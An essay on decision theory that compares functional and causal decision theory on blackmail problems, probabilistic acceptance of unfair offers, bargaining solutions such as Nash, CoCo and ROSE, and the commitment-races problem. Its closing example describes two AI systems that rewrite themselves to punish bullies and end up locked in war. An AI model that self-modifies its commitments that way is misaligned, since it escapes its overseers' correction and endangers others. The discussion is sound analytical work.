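Real blackmailers make mistakes, and a refuser who receives a letter by mistake loses $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who always recognizes payers but mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability 0.0009. A policy of paying costs $1,000, while a policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, so the FDT target refuses, even when he has the letter in his hand and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged him. If the blackmailer is slightly less accurate, with an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and he pays. The paper gives this rate as 0.011%, apparently by mistake.

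The paper doesn't state a general threshold, but one can work it out by assuming that she is equally accurate about both kinds of target. Suppose she blackmails payers with probability q and refusers with probability 1 − q. Let L be the damage she threatens and d her demand. Paying then costs qd on average and refusing costs (1 − q)L. Refusing is cheaper when (1 − q)L < qd, which is to say when

q > L / (L + d).

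| Case | Damage L | Demand d | Accuracy above which refusing is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Blackmail | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| The shoes and the broken arm | 100 | 10 | 90.9% |
| Demand as large as the damage | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50% |

The calculation assumes that a payer loses only the demand, that a refuser suffers the full damage, and that neither choice affects anyone's later behaviour. If the blackmailer kept returning to a payer until she had collected ten payments of $1,000, the threshold in Mechanical Blackmail would fall from 99.9% to about 99%. If she sends letters to everybody, payers and refusers receive equally many, so q no longer measures accuracy and the target should pay whenever the demand is smaller than the damage. This problem is most serious with opponents who commit to a threat without predicting what anyone will do.

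FDT therefore implies that one should refuse a threat when the threatener's decision depends closely enough on whether one would refuse, not that one should always refuse. The greater the damage relative to the demand, the closer that dependence must be. Even if the universe were worth only a thousand trillion dollars, refusing the aliens who want five dollars to spare it would be the cheaper policy only if their error rate were below about one in 200 trillion. The dath ilani rule concerns ideal agents, who could perhaps predict one another that well, but its absolute form depends on their being able to do so.

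Whether a policy of refusal deters a blackmailer also depends on how much she risks. In Mechanical Blackmail she gains $1,000 if the target pays and loses $1,000,000 if he refuses, so she should run the program only if she is more than 99.9% sure he will pay. A careful blackmailer with those payoffs will seldom threaten a refuser. If a refusal would cost her only $10, however, she would profit on average from threatening anyone with more than about a 1% chance of paying. Many refusers would then receive letters, unless they could make her almost certain that they would refuse. A policy of refusal therefore protects people better when the blackmailer would lose more by carrying out the threat.

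### Once the letter has come

These averages include cases in which no letter arrives, but a target who is reading a letter knows that one has arrived. From then on, it seems that refusing can only cost him money.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a version of the FDT paper for a journal and recommended major revisions. The editors rejected the paper, and he published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one of his examples, Donald has committed an indiscretion and Stormy is thinking of blackmailing him. Exposing her as a blackmailer would hurt them both, and would hurt him more than paying her. She knows this, so she blackmails him. Schwarz agrees that Donald would be better off if he were irrational enough to expose her and she knew it. But philosophers have long accepted that irrational people are sometimes better off, and Schwarz does not think this makes them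 rational.

Schwarz then makes the demand very small. Somebody will ruin you unless you pay $1, once. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions extremely well, though not infallibly, and you will certainly never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay and calls the contrary advice "insane". You are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be, so it doesn't help that people who refuse are seldom blackmailed.

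One of Schwarz's readers objected that an FDT agent would pay $1 if the blackmailer were fallible enough. That is correct, but as Schwarz answered, FDT still implies refusal if she is reliable enough. If ruin is equivalent to losing $100,000, the formula above puts the threshold at about 99.999% reliability, and a single case above it is enough for Schwarz's objection to FDT.

MacAskill, a moral philosopher, turns the intuition into a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. A decision-maker who is certain what the world is like and what each act will lead to should choose the act with the highest payoff. FDT violates this principle. In his example, Bomb, you must take one of two open boxes. If you take Left, the bomb inside will burn you to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right, and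 she erred once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn what you did.

Under FDT, you should take Left and burn to death. If your function returned "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and left the box empty, and you would have saved $100. Judged by the prior probabilities, this policy is better unless burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100. You are like a refuser who has received a letter by mistake, except that your death is worse and the policy saves you less. Bomb also differs in that nobody is threatening you and the predictor gains nothing.

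These objections also bear on the claim that FDT agents end up with more. Among people who have received the letter, those who pay do much better than those who refuse. FDT agents do better only if one also counts the people who never received it. Schwarz grants that someone designing an agent to do well over its lifetime could reasonably count them, but he denies that this determines what the agent should do when it is holding the letter.

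### Judging the policy

Defenders of FDT reply that we should judge the policy, since a policy of refusing keeps most refusers from ever seeing a letter. In comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski compares the unlucky person in Bomb to a gambler who accepted a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, and lost. The gambler's regret doesn't make the bet a bad one. Demski also thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to be in it, so that we can judge the agents' policies by their results over the whole process. Bomb starts with the predictor's note and leaves out the overwhelmingly likely cases in which someone who takes Left finds it empty.

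The comparison with a gambler is inexact because he can't withdraw a bet he has placed, whereas the person facing the bomb can still take the other box. A critic can accept that taking Left was the better policy and still ask why anyone should carry it out.

A better reply uses another of Parfit's examples. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver will take him to the city only if she believes he will pay her $1,000 on arrival, and she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he is lying. Once he has reached the city, she can't make him pay. Guaranteed Payoffs implies that he should keep the money, since he has already been saved and is certain to be $1,000 better off. But people who reason this way rarely get out of the desert. Many people who would never take the bomb think the traveller should pay, though the two cases have a similar structure. Part of their reason may be that he should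 be grateful to the driver or keep his promise, and neither applies to a dead predictor or a blackmailer.

Another advantage of FDT is that an agent who follows it would never want to change theories, even after receiving the blackmailer's letter. A CDT agent would pay to become the kind of agent that refuses, if it could do so before the blackmailer makes her prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares think it odd to call a theory correct when following it means abandoning it as soon as possible.

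MacAskill accepts the advice without accepting FDT. He proposes using CDT to assess characters and rules as well as acts. Paying would then be the right act, though the right sort of person to be might still be one who refuses. This is close to what Parfit said about the threat-ignorer. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, makes the same argument about a blackmailer who demands $100. It argues that it is better to be disposed to refuse, but that once the blackmailer has made her demand, paying is a cheap way to avoid having one's life ruined.

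Schwarz would instead build agents with different preferences. If Donald were proud enough to prefer ruining Stormy to paying her, refusing would be his best act under CDT, and Stormy would leave him alone if she knew this. Evolution may have given people a vengeful streak for this reason. But such an agent really does prefer mutual ruin to paying, and would still prefer it if Stormy had misjudged him or did not care what he would do. An FDT agent wants only its own money and safety, and would pay if it learned that she threatened everyone, whether or not they would pay.

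Some defenders say instead that the person with the letter can't be sure he is real. If the blackmailer predicts by simulating her target, he may be the simulation, and refusing would then stop the threat before it reached anyone. Schwarz answers that the target knows he is real. A commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that a target who cares only about himself should pay even if he is unsure, because he will vanish whatever he decides if he is the simulation, and refusing will ruin him if he is real. The argument works only if he cares about the real person as much as about himself, as UDT in its usual form assumes.

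*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* tries to settle the dispute without claiming that refusal is rational. Everyone agrees that if you can bind yourself to refuse before a good predictor considers blackmailing you, you should. The essay proposes committing, as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. Someone who has made this commitment refuses the blackmailer and takes the bomb out of loyalty to their past self, and may admit that the act itself is irrational. The essay's author prefers the original theory and offers this version to people who find the original's claims about rationality absurd.

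Committing in advance to refuse would remove most of the practical disagreement for agents who can really make such a commitment in time. It doesn't help someone who never thought about blackmail until the letter came. Under functional decision theory he should refuse anyway, because the blackmailer was already predicting his reasoning. Critics of the theory reply that he has made no commitment and has no reason to act as if he had. The two sides disagree about whether a rational act is the best one available now or the one that belongs to the best policy. Both may be right about what happens to people who pay and people who refuse, so more examples of this kind are unlikely to settle the matter.

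### What counts as running the same function?

Other objections matter even if one agrees that policies come first. FDT depends on knowing which events would change if one's decision function gave a different output, and nobody has a general method for working this out. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

Part of the trouble is that the supposition is mathematically impossible. If a function returns "refuse" for a certain input, it could no more return "pay" than 6288 + 1048 could equal something other than 7336. Schwarz points out that in ordinary logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if the target's function returned "pay", the blackmailer would both send a letter and not send one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, some of which must be false, and that people manage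 well enough when they think about how others predict them. This is some evidence that a method for such reasoning exists, but it doesn't show what the method is.

It is also unclear when two systems run the same function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that adds a minus sign to every answer that normally lacks one and drops it from every answer that normally has one. If the sign means "negative" there, the calculator computes a different function from ours, but if it means "positive", it computes the same function in a different notation. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which function it is really computing. In that case there may be no fact about whether a predictor has run your function, and so no fact about what you should do. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog replied that the philosopher of mind David Chalmers has an account of when a physical system carries out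 a computation, and that by this account the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels. Demski thinks anyone who believes minds are computations needs such an account anyway, though he admits that a satisfying one is hard to find.

Most predictors don't run anybody's decision function. MacAskill gives the example of a predictor who has noticed that Scottish people tend to choose one way and English people the other. She may predict better than chance while knowing nothing about how a particular Scot thinks. On the most natural reading of FDT, her guess is merely correlated with his decision, as the lesion is with smoking, so he should choose as a CDT agent would. Demski is willing to accept this for very crude predictors, but adds that if Scots tend to choose alike for some reason, other Scots might also have chosen differently if this one had, and her guess would then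 depend slightly on his decision.

MacAskill finds it implausible that a small change in how a predictor works could change which act is right. Demski replies that every theory of expected value has such switching points, since a tiny change in the numbers can always make one option overtake another. This seems right, but FDT lacks a way to calculate where the switching point lies when the predictor's model is only roughly like the target's own reasoning.

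Schwarz's example Procreation raises the opposite worry, that FDT may treat too many choices as linked. A man is wondering whether to have children, which would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore seems to recommend that he have children, although his choice can't affect his own birth. Some readers replied that the case is inconsistent, because the father's existence depended on his own choice in the same way only if the grandfather had faced the same problem, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz answered that the man needs only some reason to believe that his father's choice was the same. It is hard to say who is right without an exact account of when two choices come from the same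 function.

Ordinary blackmail falls between these examples. A blackmailer who picks her target because he is rich and married hasn't reasoned about how he would respond to a letter. Refusing her gives him none of the protection that FDT describes, and if she will carry out her threat, he should probably pay. A blackmailer who has known him for years and asks herself what he would do is relying on something much closer to his reasoning. The accuracy threshold applies only to the part of her success that comes from predicting him in this way. A blackmailer could be right about 99.9% of her targets just because nearly everybody pays, and she would then send a letter to almost every refuser too.

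## How can one answer an unfair demand without rewarding it?

Always refusing unfair demands does no harm as long as it deters them, but it can't deter them all. Some people misjudge their target, and others honestly believe they are asking for no more than their share. A person who always refuses takes the full loss each time this happens, but always yielding invites more demands. Dath ilani children learn a compromise called probabilistic acceptance, accepting an unfair demand just rarely enough that making it is not worthwhile.

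### The jellychip lesson

The children first divide twelve jellychips in the plain ultimatum game, then move on to the puzzle machine. Some of its puzzles are much harder for one player than for the other, and the children feel that whoever worked harder should get more, but they can't agree on how much. One child suggests that both players rate their own effort from 0 to 12 and divide the jellychips in that ratio, which works only if neither exaggerates. The answer from Golarion is to split equally anyway, since the hard puzzles even out over many games and nobody can gain by overstating her effort. The children do not settle on this.

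The next day some older children teach them the solution to the plain game. If 6:6 is fair and the proposer offers you a 7:5 split, you roll a die to accept with a probability slightly less than 6/7. She then gets, on average, slightly less than 7 × 6/7 = 6, so she would have done better to offer 6:6. If she offers 8:4, you accept with a probability a little further below 6/8, so that she does slightly worse still.

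The adults in charge, called Watchers, insist that this is not retaliation. A child who wanted to retaliate would try to hurt the proposer more for a greedier offer. Under the rule, the responder refuses greedier offers more often, but only because they would otherwise bring the proposer more. The proposer's average stays just below 6 whether she asks for 7 or for 11. The responder only removes the profit from unfairness, because the proposer may have made a mistake, which is easy to do when one player's puzzle was harder. If the responder always refused unfair offers, both players would get nothing when the proposer was wrong by one jellychip. The responder still averages about 4.3 in that case under the rule.

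*Probabilistic Negotiation*, a LessWrong post about the scene, also quotes a warning that carrying out counterfactual threats in real life is much more complicated, and that the children will not study it realistically for several years. The lesson is therefore about dividing gains, and applying it to robbers and blackmailers goes beyond what it teaches.

When the children return to the puzzle machine, they are less angry. A child sometimes rolls the die and turns an offer down, but the proposer knows that everyone follows the same rule and doesn't take the refusal as a punishment. Children who are unsure what is fair offer an extra jellychip to be safe, and some responders toss one back because they think they got too much. Refusals should become rarer as the children come to agree about what is fair. Dath ilani would use the same rule with real aliens, though they would not toss anything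 back.

The rule also gives the children no reason to lie about what they think is fair. Suppose everybody else thinks a 6:6 split is fair, and one girl claims that she deserves 7. When somebody offers her 6, she has to treat the offer as unfair and accept with a probability just below 5/6, so she averages just under 5. If she instead claims to deserve only 5, people will offer her 5. With either lie, she gets about one jellychip less than the 6 she would get by being honest. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, a page from an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to create, draws the same conclusion about adults. People who use this rule do best by sharing others' idea of fairness, even if that idea is arbitrary.

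### Halfway bargains and dice

Yudkowsky had worked on this problem for years before he wrote the scene. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), he considered two programs that can read each other's code. They play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they always cooperate, they get 12 each, and if they always defect, 8 each. One might insist on defecting once while the other cooperates throughout, which would give the defector 14 and its partner 9. The partner would get more than 8, but Yudkowsky thinks it should refuse, because if it accepted, every opponent that could read its code would offer it the same terms.

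But the opponent may honestly believe that the fair result is 13 for itself and 11 for its partner. If both insist on their own idea of fairness, they end up with 8 each. Yudkowsky proposed that they settle on a result worse than either ideal, such as 11 for the opponent and 10 for its partner. The opponent then gets less than the 12 it could have had from an equal split, and its partner gets less than the 11 it could have had by giving way, so neither gains from having a different idea of fairness. An agent could prepare a list of such fallbacks, for example 100 each, then 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. Each step must leave the other side worse off, even if the agent loses more.

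Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested a less wasteful compromise in the comments. Each side should get what the other thinks it deserves, which here means 12 for the opponent and 11 for its partner. Both do better than under Yudkowsky's version. But another commenter noticed that the opponent would get 12 whatever it thought its partner deserved, so even a slightly spiteful opponent could decide that its partner deserved only 8. Dath ilani accept a 7:5 split with *slightly less* than 6/7 probability for the same reason. At exactly 6/7, the proposer would average 6 whether it proposed that split or an even one, so it would lose nothing by being greedy.

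*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) restates Yudkowsky's idea mathematically by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. These versions need a compromise that the two sides can carry out. A game with four rounds allows several, but a responder facing a machine with one button can only accept or reject the offer. He can produce any average of those two outcomes by rolling a die to decide between them.

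Arbital's page has an exact formula for dividing $10. The responder accepts any offer of at least $5, and accepts a lower offer q with probability

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01.

The exponent of 1.01 makes an unfair offer earn the proposer slightly less than the $5 she would get from an equal split. She averages about $4.99 if she offers $4 and about $4.97 if she offers $1. Many harsher curves would also deter her, but the dath ilani rule is the most lenient one that still makes unfairness unprofitable. One reader, before seeing the solution, proposed accepting any fraction of the money with a probability equal to that fraction. This also makes an equal split the proposer's best offer, but the responder would accept $4 only 40% of the time and would turn down half of all fair offers.

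A proposer can use the rule too. If a responder vows to refuse anything below $9, the proposer can offer $9 a little less than 5/9 of the time and otherwise offer less, which the responder will refuse. The responder then averages less than $5, so the vow gains him nothing.

### The rule for threats

A proposer whose offer is refused gets nothing, but a threatener who carries out her threat often loses something by doing so. In September 2024, a LessWrong post extended probabilistic acceptance to such cases. Its main example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If both go straight, each gets −100. If only one swerves, he gets −1 and the other gets 5, and if both swerve, they get nothing. They could toss a fair coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average of 2. Suppose one driver announces that she will go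 straight regardless. The other should swerve about 97% of the time, so that she averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than she would average from the coin toss.

The post works through particular cases, but they follow from a general formula that is easy to derive. Suppose the demander gets T if the target yields, F under a fair deal, and −c if he refuses, so that c is what a refusal costs her. If he yields with probability p, her average is pT − (1 − p)c. A fair deal is better for her when

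pT − (1 − p)c < F,

or equivalently when

p < (F + c) / (T + c).

The target should therefore yield with a probability just below (F + c)/(T + c). The table's first four results come from the story and its readers. The last two are new calculations based on the payoffs given earlier for the blackmail letter and the robber.

| Demand | T | F | c | Yield with probability just below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
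| 7 of 12 jellychips | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6/7, or 86% |
| $6 of $10, leaving $4 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5/6, or 83% |
| $9 of $10, leaving $1 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 5/9, or 56% |
| Going straight in Chicken | 5 | 2 | 100 | 102/105, or 97% |
| Mechanical Blackmail | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| The shoes and the broken arm | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1/3, or 33% |

In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer risks so much that even a very small chance of refusal deters her. If the letter came anyway, her target would lose about $2,000 on average, half from paying and half from the one-in-a-thousand chance that he refuses. If he always refused, he would lose $1,000,000. In Chicken, a target who follows the rule averages about −4. He gets −1 if he always swerves, and −100 if he never swerves and the other driver goes straight anyway.

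Dath ilan's flat refusal is the special case in which F and c are both zero. The demander deserves nothing and loses nothing by carrying out her threat, so even a small chance of payment would give her a reason to make it. When carrying out the threat would cost her something, flat refusal is stricter than deterrence requires. Keltham's advice to fight the robber is an example. With the payoffs in the table, a traveller known to hand over his shoes three times in ten would also be an unprofitable target. If a robber misjudged him and threatened him anyway, a broken arm would be less likely than if he always fought.

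The formula doesn't include the harm to the target, so the rule gives a high chance of payment only when the demander risks a lot. In Schwarz's example, somebody will ruin you unless you pay $1. If ruining you would cost her nothing, the rule again recommends always refusing. If it would cost her $10, you should pay with a probability just below 10/11, which still means accepting a 9% chance of ruin over a dollar. Anyone who found the original advice insane is unlikely to find this much better.

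If carrying out the harm would benefit her, c is negative. When F is zero, she then gains whether or not the target yields, so no chance of refusal can make her demand unprofitable. The lender who repossesses a house is in this position, which is why the rule gives no protection against warnings.

The rule also works only if the demander can predict the target's policy but not the roll of his die. Otherwise a blackmailer could send her letter only when she foresaw a roll that would make him pay. Against the perfect predictor in Mechanical Blackmail, a target who paid 99.9% of the time might lose $1,000 nearly every time, and flat refusal would protect him better.

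### How people respond to low offers

People in ultimatum game experiments also refuse low offers more often than slightly unfair ones. Arbital's page reproduces one set of acceptance rates. Multiplying each rate by the amount the proposer keeps gives the proposer's average payoff from that offer.

| Offer out of $10 | Limit under the rule | People who accept | Proposer's average against people |
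|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 63% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 56% | 20% | $1.80 |

People refuse offers of $4 about as often as the rule prescribes, and refuse lower offers much more often than it prescribes. Refusing even $1 is irrational under CDT, but proposers seem to expect low offers to be refused, since about 85% of them offer at least $4. Some people, though, accept $4 too often to deter proposers from offering it. Among those who scored well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, 92% accept $4, so a proposer who offers them $4 averages $5.52, more than she would get by offering $5.

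Harsh refusals may make sense when proposers can't tell one responder from another. Suppose most people accept $3 with 70% probability, giving the proposer an average of $4.90, while a few softer people accept it with 90% probability, giving her $6.30. If more than one person in fourteen is soft, offering everybody $3 pays better than offering $5. The others then have to refuse more often to make the $3 offer unprofitable. Arbital gives this explanation, and the example shows that it could work, but a simple taste for punishing greed would also produce harsh refusals.

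Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) found that responders were much more willing to accept $2 when the experimenter had prevented the proposer from offering any more. An ordinary dislike of inequality does not explain this. One would expect it if refusals serve, consciously or not, to influence proposers, because refusing $2 can't encourage a better offer when no better offer was possible. The result also fits people who punish bad intentions without thinking about incentives.

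### When the numbers are unknown or the bargaining continues

To use the formula, a target needs to know how much the demander would gain if he yielded and lose if he refused, and the demander has a reason to mislead him about both. Suppose the robber convinces a traveller that he would lose 90 by breaking an arm, when he would really lose 5. The traveller will think it safe to hand over his shoes 90% of the time, and the robber will gain an average of 8.5 per robbery. The LessWrong post recommends refusing outright if one knows nothing about the other side's payoffs. With partial knowledge, it recommends yielding only as often as would certainly leave the threat unprofitable. The target should therefore assume that the threatener would lose as little as is plausible by carrying out the threat. If that might be nothing and the threatener has no fair claim, the target should always refuse.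 Dath ilan's absolute rule is easier to defend for people who can't see their opponents' payoffs than for the ideal agents it is supposed to describe.

The demander's other options also matter. In Yudkowsky's example of a customer who wants paperclips, a seller might offer her fewer of them when she insists on an unfairly low price, so that she gains less than she would from a fair sale. This fails if she can buy the rest elsewhere on the same terms, so the seller has to count everything she ends up with.

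Second offers cause the same mistake. Suppose a proposer first offers to keep $9 and give the responder $1, and he accepts about half the time. Whenever he refuses, she offers $5 each. She averages 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = $7, and he averages $3. He has treated refusal as if it left her with nothing, when it leaves her with $5. With c = −5, the formula gives (5 − 5)/(9 − 5) = 0, so he should always refuse her first offer if he expects a fair one to follow.

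He could instead vow never to consider another unfair offer after refusing one, but this would not stop her from opening at 9:1 and then offering 5:5. Refusing to bargain any further after a single roll of the die would stop her, but it would also rule out some useful deals. For example, a seller might turn to another buyer, find that he pays less than she hoped, and come back with a better offer. Her first customer can't easily tell whether she has learned something or had planned to come back all along. The LessWrong post suggests rejecting early offers, making counteroffers, and rolling the die only when the other side has reached its best offer. That works if one can recognize a final offer, which is often the hardest part of bargaining.

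*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt to use the rule at work. The head of a risk analytics team told his boss beforehand how likely he would be to stay after each possible performance rating. The probability was 100% for the highest rating, 90% for an average one, 70% for a below-average one and 50% if the company put him on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and stayed. His boss didn't see the roll or ask for proof of it.

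He did not say how he chose the percentages. If the company stood to lose just the benefit of employing him, 90% was low enough to deter an unfair rating only if a fair one would have cost less than a tenth of that benefit. One commenter doubted that such a curve could get a better offer than a simple threat to leave, and thought it might tempt an optimistic boss to gamble that he would stay. Another expected that colleagues in a company less used to thinking about risk would see him as a man who played nasty games when he did not get his way.

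### The cost of honest disagreement

Even if both sides follow the rule, they lose something whenever they disagree about what is fair. If the proposer honestly thinks she deserves $6 and the responder thinks $5 each is fair, they lose the whole $10 slightly more than one time in six. The damage is usually modest in a single game, but it grows when a joint project needs many separate agreements. If the partners disagree this much about each of ten agreements, and any refusal ends the project, it has only about a 16% chance of going ahead. They would do much better to negotiate the whole project at once.

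One reader worried that real negotiations involve so many issues that refusals might do almost as much harm as flat refusal, unless people revised their ideas of fairness after being turned down. But someone who becomes more generous each time he is refused is easy to exploit, because others can refuse him on purpose. The reply was that children can learn from refusals because they are still finding out how hard each puzzle is, but adults bargaining with aliens should not move towards a lopsided split just because the aliens keep refusing. This protects the adults from exploitation, but it also means that honest disagreements between strangers may never go away.

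Some loss seems unavoidable. According to Arbital's page, Yudkowsky devised the rule after Armstrong had proved that any bargaining method that always reaches the Pareto boundary, where neither side can gain unless the other loses, gives people a reason to lie about their preferences. Shlomi makes the same point with an example in which a fair trade would give each side $10, but the other trader demands a deal worth $15 to her and $4 to you. Under the rule, you accept with a probability just below two in three. The occasional refusals waste money, but they make it unprofitable for her to misrepresent what she wants.

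### Where does the fair share come from?

The rule requires a fair share, F, but does not define it. In his 2013 post, Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" definition of fairness and asks what an agent should do with it. The mathematician John Nash had proposed a definition in 1950. His solution is the outcome that maximizes the product of each side's gains over the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they strike no bargain. Doubling all the numbers for one side's payoffs doubles every product and leaves the choice unchanged, so the method does not require comparing one person's units with another's. When two people divide $10 and would otherwise get nothing, the product x(10 − x) is largest when each gets $5.

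The result depends heavily on the disagreement point. In 1953 Nash extended his solution to games in which the players can influence that point. Each player first commits to a threat that it will carry out if they fail to agree, and the two then divide the gains over what they would get if both threats were carried out. A player who can hurt the other at little loss to itself ends up with more, even if neither threat is ever carried out, so this solution is a poor starting point for deciding how much a blackmailer deserves.

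The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, extends to any number of players. It gives each player the average of what he adds by joining the group, taken over every order in which the players could join one at a time. With two players, each gets what he could have had alone plus half of what they gain by working together. Arbital's page gives the example of a used car that is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer in town. The sale creates $3,000 of value, which they should split evenly by setting the price at $6,500.

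One reader applied the Shapley value to the puzzle machine. If a girl needs 3 jellychips to make up for her effort and a boy needs 1 to make up for his, 8 of the 12 jellychips they earn are gains. Each should gain 4, so she gets 7 and he gets 5. Dividing the jellychips in proportion to effort, as one of the dath ilani children suggested, would give her 9 and him 3, and she would gain three times as much as he would. The calculation assumes that they know each other's effort, which the children were shouting about.

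The computer scientist Adam Kalai and the economist Ehud Kalai developed the CoCo ("cooperative-competitive") value for games in which players can pay each other. It divides a game into two parts. In the cooperative part, the players earn the largest total they can and share it equally. In the competitive part, each player tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's, and the player who comes out ahead receives half the difference from the other. *Unifying Bargaining*, a sequence of LessWrong posts by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, shows that Nash's solution and the CoCo value are special cases of a more general solution.

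All these methods can reward threats, depending on how one calculates what each player would get without an agreement. In 2022 Diffractor proposed an alternative, the ROSE value. One requirement was that a player should gain nothing from acquiring a button that hurts the other player without benefiting whoever presses it.

### A cider press and a match

An invented game shows the difference. Alice and Bob can make cider together. If both work, each earns 5, and if either stays home, neither earns anything. Alice also owns a barn worth 20. As long as nobody can touch the barn, every method gives each of them 5.

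Now Bob gets a match. He can burn down Alice's barn at no cost or gain to himself. They can still earn 10 together, but in the competitive part of the CoCo value Bob can now put himself 20 ahead of Alice. He gets half of 10 plus half of 20, which is 15, and Alice gets 5 − 10 = −5. She earns 5 from the cider and pays him 10 to leave her barn alone. Nash's method with threats gives the same result. The disagreement point is now −20 for Alice and 0 for Bob. An agreement raises their total from −20 to 10, and they split the gain of 30 equally, so each gains 15.

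The ROSE value stays at 5 each. The calculation has each player in turn choose an action first, assuming the other will then do whatever is best for himself. The player who goes first can instead pay the other to do what is best for the two of them together, as long as the other ends up no worse off, and keep whatever is left. Diffractor calls this remainder the surplus that a player can extract. Each player's ROSE value is half of the best total they can earn together, plus half of the difference between his surplus and the other's.

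If Alice goes first, she works, and Bob would earn 5 by working too, so she can extract 10 − 5 = 5. The match makes no difference, because Bob has no reason to light it if he cares only about his own payoff. If Bob goes first and works, he can also extract 5. If he burns the barn as well, the total and the amount he has to leave Alice both fall by 20, so he still extracts 5. Each player therefore gets half of 10 plus half of (5 − 5), which is 5.

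Suppose that burning the barn would let Bob collect nails worth 1. He would then have a reason of his own to burn it, and his announcement would be a warning. The ROSE value gives him 6 and Alice 4, so she pays him exactly what he would give up by leaving the barn alone. The CoCo value would give him 15.5. One commenter argued that this small payment under the ROSE value is reasonable and that a bargaining method should allow it. But the calculation takes Bob's payoffs as given. If he had taught himself to enjoy fires so that he could collect from his neighbours, Alice would have to pay for that enjoyment too, so the ROSE value does not protect against the robber who trains himself to like breaking arms.

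Diffractor proved that the ROSE value is the only acceptable solution in a simpler kind of game, where one player acts and the other can only pay. The proof assumes that each player gets at least what he could guarantee himself, that duplicate actions change nothing, that the players waste nothing, that the acting player never suffers from having more options, and that costless threats have no effect. Diffractor had no equally satisfying proof for games in which both players act. Some subtler conditional threats still benefit the threatener under the ROSE value, though only in proportion to what carrying out the threat is worth to him. When players can't pay each other, there may be several ROSE solutions, and the players would have to bargain over which to use.

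The method can also seem unfair when nobody makes a threat. Suppose a baker has baked a loaf that he must either sell to one particular customer or throw away. Under the ROSE value she owes him about a cent, because any payment is better for him than throwing the loaf away. He could avoid this by agreeing on a price before he spends $1 on ingredients, but many people would think she owed him more than a cent even if he hadn't. A method that resists threats may therefore still do badly at fairness in trade.

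Even if Alice and Bob accept 5 each as fair, probabilistic acceptance gives her limited protection against Bob's threat to burn her barn. If Bob demands 15 anyway, and loses only his share of the cider when she refuses, she should yield with a probability just below 5/15. Her barn then burns down about two times in three. She averages about −15, compared with −5 if she always gives in, so the policy is worth having only if it usually stops Bob from making the demand.

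## What if the other side has already committed itself?

Alice's policy of refusal can stop Bob only if he considers it before making his demand. Suppose he doesn't. He rigs the match to a timer that will burn her barn at noon unless she pays him 15, makes sure he can't disarm it, and only then tells her. Nothing Alice decides can now change how the timer is set. If she pays for that reason, Bob has gained by acting before considering her policy, and other people have a reason to copy him.

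### The race to commit

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters more. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out her steering wheel wins, because the other sees it and swerves. If they are dividing a pie, the first to commit to taking most of it will usually get it.

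"First" refers here to the order in which the agents learn about each other, which may differ from clock time. A driver who tore out her wheel yesterday gains nothing if the other driver never finds out. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a LessWrong essay on the book, retells an example about two people who must meet to collect a prize. One radios that he is sitting on a hill and that his radio can transmit but not receive. The other spends two days climbing rocks and crossing streams to reach him. After they split the prize, she learns that he broke the radio on purpose, which left her unable to argue about who should walk.

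An agent can get the same advantage by not thinking about what its opponent will do. Predicting what an opponent will probably do is a rough substitute for hearing it from him, and a coward who predicts that the opponent won't back down has to adapt. Kokotajlo's agents therefore have a reason to commit early, while they still know little about each other or about game theory, so their commitments may be bad.

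In his main example, two AI systems think briefly about the problem and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above Nash's solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into war.

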